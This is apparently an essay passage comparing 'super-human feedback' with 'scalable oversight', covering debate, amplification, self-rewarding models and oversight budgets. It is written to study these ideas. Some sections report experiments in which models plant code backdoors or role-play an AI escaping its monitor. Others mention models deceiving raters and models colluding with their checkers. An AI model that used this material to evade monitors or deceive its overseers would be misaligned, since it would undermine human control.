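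The user makes the final judgment here too. Leike and colleagues describe the method as a form of amplification that trains the agent on a learned reward instead of having it imitate answers. The assistants help evaluate an answer, which may be quite different from the task the agent is being trained to do. In their example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, the assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose. None of them has to be able to write a novel. The method relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, though it may hold if the user also asks for an explanation.

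Together, the assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a summary mentions costs, $A_2$ may learn to leave costs out whenever the summary reads more smoothly without them. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next or whether later agents can be made to correct them. As the series gets longer, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and takes more on trust. By $A_5$, the user's choice between two outputs might depend almost entirely on what $A_4$ reports about them.

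### A team of humans

Krueger adds groups of humans to the list, a method that needs no AI. Three raters could look at the two summaries together, and if one of them had read the chapter on dams, the group would probably pick B. The proposals for the other methods had already drawn on human groups. Christiano and colleagues compare H and the copies of X to a team, and cite the success of human organisations as support for their main assumption. They expect the copies to be easier to manage than people, who have careers and conflicting preferences, because the copies train only to solve the problem in front of them. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy if a single judge is too biased.

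In a team, the other members have intentions too, a difficulty that is partly hidden with the AI methods. If they tell H what the report says and leave the choice to H, the feedback still reflects H's intentions and is better informed. If all three vote, the label reflects what the majority wants. This hardly matters for the question about the dam, since all three presumably want an accurate summary. But on a question of style, two people who like long summaries can outvote an H who likes short ones. Training on that vote may produce a more popular model while conveying less of what H wanted.

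### Which human is the baseline?

Almost any kind of help looks good against a weak enough baseline. A search tool should give better feedback than a rater who has two minutes and no copy of the report, but it may not do better than the same rater with the report and a free afternoon. Similarly, a team of three lay people may do worse than one flood engineer. Krueger's definition allows any of these people to be H, so a claim that some method gives super-human feedback is not very informative unless it specifies who H is, what H can see and how long H has.

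The definition also makes H both the person who gives the baseline feedback and the person whose intentions count. In commercial training these are usually different people. A developer decides what the model should do, and hired raters supply the labels. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, coached their raters to judge summaries as the researchers would. That made the feedback better if H is one of the researchers, but if H is one of the raters, it may have replaced H's own idea of a good summary with the researchers' idea.

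Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only one agent and one user. They explicitly leave aside whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. Krueger's H looks like the same simplification.

### Checking feedback against what someone wants

Suppose H picks summary A when working alone and summary B when working with an assistant. We can't settle which pick better expresses H's intentions by asking H, since H has given both answers.

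Krueger discussed a similar case with other researchers, imagining two copies of himself who make the same decision, one with AI helpers and one without, and reach different conclusions. He was more ready to trust the copy without helpers, because he worried that the helpers might have an undesirable influence. In the same exchange, he argued that these methods should do at least as well as an unaided person with the same amount of time, because the person is in charge and can ignore the advice. These two views are hard to reconcile, because a person has to recognise bad advice to ignore it, and the flood-report rater needs advice precisely because two minutes is too short to check anything.

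We still need a standard other than what H says on the day. One candidate is what H would say after long reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". For the flood report, H's judgment after reflection is close to the thorough evaluation, and researchers could test a method against it. They would give H two hours on a sample of comparisons, then check whether H's two-minute picks matched the results better with assistance than without.

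Krueger considered a more demanding version of the test, in which a person may deliberate for as long as they like, and saw that it can't be run where it would be most useful. Researchers can compare a method with deliberation only on questions where deliberation finishes reasonably soon. They would then have to hope that the method also works on questions that would take a person billions of years. Another participant doubted that AI helpers could reproduce such deliberation at all if it depends on things in a person's mind that the person can't observe or report. More deliberation time also doesn't fix every mistake, as the experiment by Saunders and colleagues showed.

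Another candidate is H with full information, meaning what H would choose if H knew all the relevant facts. This standard credits a colleague who tells H something H could never have worked out, such as that the engineers withdrew a chapter of the report after publishing it. It also suits experiments, because researchers could withhold information from a judge and reveal it afterwards. Irving and colleagues propose giving debaters information the judge can't see, as a substitute for debaters that think better than the judge. But nobody can take in every relevant fact about a large enough subject, so someone has to choose which facts H sees and in what order, and that choice can steer H as effectively as an argument can.

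Expert agreement is the easiest standard to apply. Researchers ask a flood engineer which summary is better and count how often the feedback matches the engineer's choice. This is reasonable if the engineer wants the same thing as H and just knows more, but it can give the wrong result if they want different things.

An example with invented numbers shows how wrong this is. H compares 100 pairs of summaries. In 70 pairs, one summary contains a factual error, and both H and the expert would want the accurate one. In the other 30, both summaries are accurate, but H wants the plainer one and the expert wants the more technical one. H identifies the accurate summary in 50 of the 70 pairs when working alone, and in 65 with an assistant that checks facts. A second assistant is just as good with facts but also argues for technical writing, and it persuades H to choose the more technical summary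 in 20 of the 30 pairs.

| Feedback | Picks matching what an informed H wants | Picks matching the expert |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | 80 | 50 |
| H with the fact-checking assistant | 95 | 65 |
| H with the assistant that also argues about style | 75 | 85 |

The persuasive assistant is easily the best by expert agreement, but worse than no assistant by H's own standards. The second verdict would change if H, after enough thought, permanently came to favor technical writing, so the reflection and information standards can also disagree with each other.

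Krueger's wording favours a standard based on H over one based on experts. But researchers can score feedback against a right answer far more easily than against an intention. The digit experiment measured whether the judge reached the truth, which is part of what most people want from feedback but doesn't cover what they would do with it.

### When the model scores itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) later used the phrase in a different sense in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where they wrote that "future models require superhuman feedback" to become superhuman agents. They were concerned that human performance might limit a reward model that learns from human preferences, and that a reward model that stays fixed during training can't improve along with the policy. To address both problems, they had the language model score its own outputs.

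The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 good responses written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. To make the grading examples, they had a model write evaluations and kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The rest of the training needed no more human labels. Another model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four responses to each. It then graded each response three times, out of five, and the researchers averaged the grades. The best and worst responses became a preference pair. The model trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and the improved model began the next round.

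After the initial fine-tuning, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Two rounds of training on its own grades raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the researchers had added no new grading examples. It gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning, and the average length of its responses more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the length might explain some of the gain and that they had run only three iterations in a single setting. They expected the improvement to level off in practice.

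None of this showed that the feedback was superhuman. The researchers measured the judge by its agreement with human rankings, so a judge better than the people who made the rankings would lose marks wherever it improved on them.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) traced the levelling-off to the training loop, which trains the model to write better responses but not to judge them better. The researchers added a third role, in which the same model compares its own judgments and trains on the better ones, so it was still marking its own work at every level. They also reduced the bias towards length by preferring the shorter of two responses with similar scores. The much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct started by winning 22.9% of comparisons on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that adjusts for length, and reached 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length correction reached 35.5%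 and had almost stopped improving by the last round.

Later research has examined that circularity more closely. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied a related kind of self-rewarding, in which the reward depends on the model's confidence, and found that models tend to over-reward mistakes they are confident about. Training then reinforces those mistakes. Combining the rewards of several different models reduced the problem and brought performance to within 3.6% of training with verifiable rewards. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) goes further, arguing that lasting improvement needs a signal from outside the model's own preferences, and that adding a second model as a checker isn't enough because the two can drift into tacit cooperation. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) is more favourable and claims theoretical guarantees for the iterative method. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement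 in AI* (2026), cites evidence that language models have an internal signal of whether their current attempt is going well, which would give self-rewarding a real basis. But it says the most consequential open question in this line of work is whether models that train their own verifiers escape the circularity or just move it elsewhere.

A model that scores itself can give super-human feedback in Krueger's sense, depending on what its scores are meant to measure. His definition doesn't require a person to make each judgment, and in all three of his original methods a model can stand in for the person most of the time. Suppose a model had learned from H's considered choices that H puts accuracy first. It could read the whole flood report in seconds and pick summary B. Its choice would count as super-human feedback if its designers built it to predict what H wants better than H can say in two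 minutes.

Yuan and colleagues had a different aim. Their grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, which almost anyone would want in an answer. The loop includes no particular H, and after the initial examples no person can correct the model if its idea of a good answer drifts. A version that kept drawing on one person's considered judgments would fit Krueger's term much better, but it would also need some of the human labour that self-rewarding was supposed to save.

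## How has the meaning of scalable oversight changed since 2016?

When Krueger proposed the term "super-human feedback" in 2019, he compared it with scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, where the difficulty is that a sound evaluation is expensive to repeat. Both differences he suggested in *My use of the phrase super human feedback*, about scalability and expense, refer to that meaning. Within a few years, though, many AI safety researchers were using "scalable oversight" to mean something much closer to what Krueger meant by "super-human feedback".

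### From human effort to safety

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) use both meanings within a few lines of each other in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide to AI accidents. Much like Amodei and colleagues, they begin with designers who have limited resources for monitoring a system, and they recommend semi-supervised learning as a first step. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), they think the issue is no longer "data efficiency or human effort" but safety. They argue that the system will eventually be so intelligent that people can't tell whether it is serving their interests or deceiving them.

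A larger oversight budget doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to design flood defences, and an engineer can check its early designs in a day. As the designs become more intricate, checking takes a week and then a month, but the engineer's verdicts are still right. Eventually a design depends on a way of modelling water flow that the engineer doesn't understand. Another month of checking then only makes the engineer more confident in a guess. Until that point, the developer has an increasingly severe version of the 2016 problem. After it, there is no thorough evaluation to ration, and the engineer may not notice the change.

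Williams and Yampolskiy offer a standard for such cases that replaces the designers' actual judgment with a hypothetical one. Phrased from the system's point of view, it is "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it."

The best-known wording of the later meaning comes from a 2022 paper by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* defines scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", with no mention of cost. Its introduction describes the goal as supervision that still works once models reach "broadly human-level performance", and cites *Concrete Problems* for it. The citation doesn't fully support this goal, since the office-cleaning robot in the 2016 paper didn't have to be better at cleaning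 than its user. But Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah co-wrote both papers, so this wasn't a misreading by outsiders.

The new definition required a different kind of experiment. Bowman and colleagues adopted "sandwiching", which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts assess the results only at the end. The long-term aim is a method that works on the first attempt with no expert to check it, because no human could serve as the expert for a system more capable than everyone. Under the 2016 definition, forbidding expert help would make little sense, because the obvious approach would be to consult experts as often as the budget allows.

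One of the experiment's two tasks still involved time pressure. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. College-educated adults could have answered the questions after reading the whole story, so the difficulty came from the time limit, as it did for the rater with two minutes and a long flood report.

Bowman and colleagues also listed methods that such experiments could test, including debate, amplification, recursive reward modeling, a variant of debate called market-making, and ordinary conversation with a chatbot. By 2022, at least one prominent paper was using "scalable oversight" for the first three, which Krueger had grouped as super-human feedback. The paper also used the same baseline as Krueger, "unaided humans".

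### Definitions that keep both problems

Other writers broadened the term without dropping its original meaning. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that aligning a language model will take a lot of high-quality feedback, which people may be unable to supply for three reasons. They may not know enough to judge the model's behaviour accurately. The model may fool them into rewarding misleading advice, so that their feedback no longer reflects what they want. Or they "could provide correct feedback with enough effort, but can't do so at scale". The third reason is very nearly the 2016 problem, while super-human feedback is meant to correct the first two.

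Anthropic proposed a single remedy for all of this, turning a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This produces more feedback per hour of human work, but the feedback may not be better than a person's. A definition that combines the problems of quantity and quality makes this difference easy to overlook.

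At least some readers already understood the term this broadly. The commenter DanielFilan quoted the passage as an example of the expected usage, which included cases where a person doesn't have enough information to give feedback. Another participant thought a different usage was slightly better, but wasn't sure it was worth trying to get people to change.

*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), is less specific about the obstacle. It discusses scalable oversight "for tasks where effective human oversight is hard to obtain", which could be because oversight is expensive or because nobody is capable of it. Elsewhere the survey emphasizes capability more. It presents scalable oversight as a response to problems with human feedback that grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks, and Ji, Qiu and colleagues want alignment techniques to extend to systems smarter than humans.

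Some definitions describe a solution rather than a problem. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the speaker describes scalable oversight as "trying to train the AIs to help us supervise". At the time, developers could still pay people to judge, for example, whether a statement was true or whether an agent had harmed anyone during a long series of actions, but the speaker expected this to stop working eventually. This definition still includes debate, but it excludes most of what Amodei and colleagues had proposed. For example, an agent that asks its user to score the 100 most informative episodes saves human labour, but no AI system helps the user judge them.

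### Krueger's own usage

Krueger's vocabulary moved in the same direction. The title of his 2023 post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, joins the two terms with a slash, and the text uses only "scalable oversight". A slash in the title of a quick post is weak evidence that he considered the terms equivalent. But he does use "scalable oversight" in its later sense, since he gives an "AI CEO" as a common motivating example for the research and contrasts such systems with ones whose behaviour unaided people feel they can competently judge.

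Krueger argues in the post that developers will probably need better sample efficiency, meaning that a system learns more from each piece of human feedback, because there won't be enough human labour. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had called essentially this problem scalable oversight. Krueger treats work on it as an alternative to scalable oversight research, which he thought looked mostly like work on making AI systems more capable. In the discussion below the post, one critic of scalable oversight research called its goal "superhuman supervision", a term hard to distinguish from Krueger's original one.

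### Amplified oversight

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since named the later problem "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle of informed oversight, which holds that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything an AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and were always right to endorse those outputs. Amplified oversight aims for this on one input and output at a time, so that a person's feedback is as good as it would be if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

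This combines the standards of full information and long reflection, either of which could serve as a test of super-human feedback. It is also close to the standard Williams and Yampolskiy suggested four years earlier.

Shah and colleagues assume that the system is superhuman, as in their example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In another of their examples, an AI system writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could check it, but they would take so long that labelling even one such contract would be prohibitively expensive. If a second AI system points to a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether it is real. As with the five-minute reading task, the people in this example are mainly short of time.

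Amplified oversight and super-human feedback share many methods and both depend on what a person wants, but they set different targets. Krueger's definition sets a minimum, the performance of one unaided person, and asks a method to aim above it. Shah and colleagues describe an ideal to approach. Suppose a rater alone picks the better flood summary in 60 of 100 pairs, and would pick it in 98 with full understanding and unlimited reflection. An assistant raises the score to 70. That clearly beats the unaided rater, but 28 of the 38 avoidable mistakes remain. (The numbers are invented.)

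Unlike Krueger's minimum, the ideal also requires access to the system's reasons. A colleague who remembers that the report rejected the dam can improve a rater's feedback without knowing why the model recommended one. An AI system may act on statistical patterns in its training data that have no short description in words. Shah and colleagues want amplified oversight to take even these patterns into account, though most of the methods they discuss rely on explanations or arguments.

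The terms also differ in scope. Shah and colleagues consider amplified oversight unnecessary where people can easily demonstrate the desired behaviour, or where the data already exists. Krueger's term still applies there if a method can improve on ordinary feedback. Amplified oversight centres on using AI systems to help judge AI systems, whereas Krueger's term also covers feedback from a team of people. Shah and colleagues also want people involved in evaluation and monitoring as well as training.

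Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to easier ones that people can hopefully answer, but Shah and colleagues point out that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. For example, raters may prefer longer answers that are no better. They suggest modelling such biases and correcting for them. A correction that recovered what raters wanted from what they said would be super-human feedback in Krueger's sense, even if the original question was easy and the label cheap.

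Shah and colleagues have a new name for the problem of capability, so they can use "scalable" in something like its older sense. They describe monitoring with "efficient and scalable oversight", and recommend that a cheap system check all of a model's outputs and pass the most suspicious or unclear ones to more capable, expensive monitors. This is much like the 2016 proposal to consult the true objective occasionally and a proxy often.

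### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers haven't settled on one meaning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites *Concrete Problems* for the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) discusses systems that keep producing novel artifacts, and introduces scalable oversight by observing that nobody has the resources to inspect every artifact directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes both problems, stating that supervision fails to scale if an agent works faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

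Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield give both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), a paper about AI companies whose own research is increasingly automated. They describe the 2016 problem as "effectively using limited amounts of human oversight to align the training of AI models", then give the definition by Bowman and colleagues without commenting on the difference. Earlier in the paper, they write that the researchers who framed scalable oversight, including Amodei and colleagues, had anticipated AI output beyond human comprehension. So they attribute both meanings to the 2016 paper.

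Bodkin and colleagues are more worried about volume. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the amount of output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, work on the piece stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments. Amodei and colleagues had posed a version of that problem ten years earlier, though for training. Bodkin and colleagues make this claim even though they quote Amodei and colleagues' definition, which suggests how far the later meaning has displaced the original one.

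The idea of an oversight budget survives all the same, and one group has turned it into an optimisation problem. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask how much human review a company needs before it can rely on an AI agent. They look for the cheapest rule that makes the agent and its human reviewers reliable enough together:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y$$

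Here $\pi$ is a rule for when people step in, whereas in earlier formulas it was the model in training. $C$ is the expected cost of running the agent and reviewing its work, $R$ is the share of cases handled successfully, and $Y$ is the target. In the case study, agents audited hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The rule determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

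On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight it needs, which also depends on how well the rule picks out wrong answers. As in 2016, the reviewer's time is the scarce resource, but Chatrath and colleagues use it to check finished work, while Amodei and colleagues wanted to use it for training.

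At the other extreme, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says scalable oversight research aims to have AI agents monitor other AI agents, which leaves almost no role for a person. It objects that the monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it. Such monitoring may be useful, but it is super-human feedback only if someone uses the results for training and ties them to what a particular person wants.

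### What still separates the terms

The later sense of scalable oversight overlaps so much with super-human feedback that either term usually fits debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. In both cases, researchers want to help a person judge better than they could alone. Krueger's contrast with expensive feedback is also much weaker now, because the definition by Bowman and colleagues doesn't require feedback to be expensive. Their definition does require a system that may surpass its supervisors, while Krueger's term applies even when a rater gets help judging a model that summarises worse than they do.

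The main remaining difference is that Bowman and colleagues want supervision to keep working as models improve, and want the people using it to have good grounds for trusting the result. Suppose an assistant looks up each claim in a flood summary and tells the rater whether the report supports it. The rater learns that the claim about the dam is false and makes better choices. A more capable model then writes summaries in which every sentence is accurate, but which describe the dam's benefits at length and omit that the dam was rejected. The assistant approves every sentence, and the rater does no better than without it. The assistant gave super-human feedback on the earlier model, but it would fail as scalable oversight in the later sense.

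## Must super-human feedback be scalable?

The first difference Krueger suggested was that super-human feedback doesn't have to scale, but "scalable" can mean at least three things here. A method scales with volume if each label stays cheap as the developer buys more. It scales with capability if it keeps working after the system in training has become better at the task than the person judging it. It scales with length if human effort grows much more slowly than the length of the task, so that judging a summary of a 1,000-page report takes little longer than judging a summary of a 10-page one.

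A method can have one of these properties and lack another. Labeling 100,000 one-page memos costs about as much per memo as labeling the first hundred, but a memo 50 times longer takes raters 50 times as long to read. Engineers who test small flood barriers in a wave tank can judge a designer much cleverer than they are, because they can see whether water gets past a barrier without understanding its design, but every test takes weeks. An arbitrator in a contract dispute may need to read only one clause of a very long contract, because the two sides' lawyers agree about everything else. But each hearing is expensive, and the process fails if the better lawyer can keep the other side from finding the clause that matters.

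Krueger's definition doesn't require any of these properties. Suppose three people spend two working days on one pair of flood-report summaries. They read the whole report, argue about it, call its authors, and try to pick the summary that H would want. They will almost certainly do better than H would alone in two minutes, and the definition requires only that a method aim to do better. But each label takes 48 hours of work, so an oversight budget of 1,000 hours covers 20 labels. A report twice as long takes roughly twice as long to read. And if the model starts to rely on hydraulics that none of the three understands, more days of discussion are unlikely to help.

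### What can a developer do with 20 labels?

Twenty labels don't sound like much use for training a model. Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 judgments for summarisation alone, and Krueger's definition is about feedback for training. If people can't give a kind of feedback often enough to shape a model's behaviour, or if it stops working once the model becomes capable, it arguably isn't feedback for training in any useful sense. Every worthwhile method would then have to be scalable, even though Krueger left that condition out of the definition.

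This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to train a reward model only on the panel's labels. But the developer could instead keep the 20 verdicts as a test set and measure how often a reward model agrees with them. A test set this small could show that a reward model is very poor, but not which of two decent ones is better. A reward model that agrees with 16 of the 20 verdicts could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 100 verdicts, 80 agreements would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%, but producing that many verdicts would take 4,800 hours.

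Auditing cheap raters can take fewer labels, because a bias that raters share produces a pattern in their mistakes. In an invented example, the panel disagrees with the two-minute picks on 8 of the 20 pairs, and in all 8 the raters chose the more confident summary. If their mistakes had nothing to do with confidence, all 8 would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The developer can then rewrite the instructions, or give raters the report, before buying the next 30,000 picks. A test set or an audit is feedback for training only if the developer acts on it, for example by discarding a reward model or coaching the raters.

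Methods that fail with stronger systems can also be useful until then. A panel that can judge this year's model can help train it, even if the panel can't judge next year's. The danger is that nobody notices when the panel can no longer judge the models, since it may give its verdicts just as confidently as before.

### Mixing good labels with cheap ones

The developer can also train on a few good labels together with many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, study when this is worth doing. They adopt the 2016 definition of scalable oversight and treat it as an economic problem of how to divide a fixed budget between expensive, accurate labels and cheap, unreliable ones.

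Mallen and Belrose used yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a question is right. They used the benchmarks' own answers as the good labels. For the weak labels, they fine-tuned a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, and used its guesses. In their main experiments, a good label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents, in a made-up currency, since the expert labels they had in mind would cost far more. The model they trained on these labels was Llama-3 8B. In the basic method, it learned from the weak labels first and then from the good ones.

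The best purchase depended on the budget. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels was best, because the developer couldn't afford enough labels of either kind to finish the training, and weak ones went further. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. The developer could afford enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly everything it could from them, so the remaining money was better spent on good labels, but there wasn't enough to rely on good labels alone. From about $1,024, buying only good labels was best. These figures are averages over five datasets. For three of them, Mallen and Belrose also report the basic method's best accuracy at each budget.

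| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. The boundaries aren't sharp, since even at $1,025 the best mixture on these datasets included some weak labels, though they accounted for only about 4% of the spending.

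Mallen and Belrose also tried adding two labelled examples to each prompt, which raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same budget. Buying good labels for the cases where the model's confidence was lowest raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, a gain about the size of the error bars, and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. Christiano and colleagues also had disappointing results when they tried to choose the most informative questions, as did Ye and Benton.

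Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

This looks encouraging for a panel that can produce only 20 labels, but Mallen and Belrose think their models had mostly learned the answers before fine-tuning, and that the labels just got them to use this knowledge. They also suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made MMLU especially easy for it. A model may need only ten labels to learn that its trainers want correct answers, but it is much less likely to learn from ten labels what a particular person wants from a summary, unless that person's taste is common.

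One reader called the study a great first stab at the question but thought its models and datasets limited what it could show. Llama-3 came in only three sizes with comparable training, and the benchmarks are very different from difficult tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The reader also suggested repeating the experiments with human raters, in case weak human labels differ importantly from a weak model's. This could matter a great deal for the flood summaries, because if nearly every cheap label favours the more confident summary, the model may learn that preference thoroughly before it is trained on any good labels.

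Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that they tested only yes-or-no tasks and that their benchmarks weren't reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%. Ye and Benton's experiments with stories and research plans went beyond yes-or-no answers, but even their cheaper methods needed thousands of expert assessments. So the objection that 20 labels are too few looks largely right for open-ended work, if those labels are the only expert feedback used in training.

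### Supplying the evaluation and stretching it

Combining the two approaches answers that objection. Amodei and colleagues started from a reliable but sparse measure of the true objective and proposed ways to get more out of it. Super-human feedback can supply such a measure. The panel's verdict on the flood summaries is much closer to the thorough evaluation than H's two-minute pick, and the 2016 methods can then extend it to outputs the panel never sees, for example by training a reward model. A developer needs both approaches, because extending H's quick picks produces many predictions of the wrong summary, while the panel alone provides only 20 good labels.

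In their original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues planned to make feedback both super-human and scalable. They expected people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a reward model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. They thought this model could learn from relatively little data. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, as they assumed, the reward model doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters. Developers can test how well it imitates human judges by comparing its verdicts with theirs on the same debates.

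Stretching doesn't remove the need for fresh labels, however. Christiano and colleagues found with their Atari agents that people need to keep judging while the policy changes, so the panel would have to meet again from time to time. Super-human feedback for reinforcement learning therefore has to be repeatable, but repeating it every few weeks is a much weaker requirement than making every label cheap.

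### When the system is better than its judge

Stretching gives a developer more labels, but it doesn't help if the people giving them can no longer judge the system's work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They set language models against one another in four games, calling the overseer the "Guard" and its opponent the "Houdini". In Mafia, the Guards are five villagers who try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI system escaped.

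Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, based on its results against the others. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating $E_G$ and the Houdini has rating $E_H$, then

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

When the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, each has an even chance of winning. When the Houdini leads by 400 points, the Guard has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises linearly with that ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

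The slope of that line varied from game to game. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better as debaters, so general progress favoured oversight. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities and looked for the best number of steps. For example, two steps that each have an 80% chance of success have a 64% chance of both succeeding, which would be better than a single big step with a 50% chance.

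When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, while random play almost never wins the other games. The chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

These are extrapolations from experiments with only single steps of oversight, and the researchers acknowledge that mistakes at one step could affect the next. They also prompted the Houdinis to misbehave, and a system that had learned to deceive may behave differently.

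We can't tell from the estimates whether the overseers beat an unaided human, because no unaided human took part. In an invented example, a person working alone catches 2% of the backdoors that a much stronger model writes, and with assistance catches 10%. The method would succeed as super-human feedback if someone used the verdicts for training, but it would fail as a way to control the model because it would miss 90% of the backdoors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes comparing methods by how much better an agent scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives. That comparison doesn't measure the gain over an unaided judge either.

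Assistance can help a judge even when the system is much more capable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models solved programming and logic problems, and weaker models judged whether the answers were correct. The study compared consultancy, in which the stronger model argued for its answer unopposed, with debate, in which a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic made the judgments more accurate in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It had no measurable effect in the other two.

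The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the logic problems by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. Debate helped by 14 points in that pairing. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. All the problems also had answers that a program could check, unlike most work that needs human feedback.

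### When the task gets longer

Theoretical work on debate has mostly asked how a judge can handle a task that is too long to check. Irving and colleagues approached this by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An algorithm like this can't solve every problem alone. It can do more if a model proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only has to check it. Now let an opponent, Bob, reply to the first model, Alice, with a statement $y$. Alice can win if

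$$\exists x \;\forall y : \; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

In words, she can say something about the question $q$ that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would take exponentially long.

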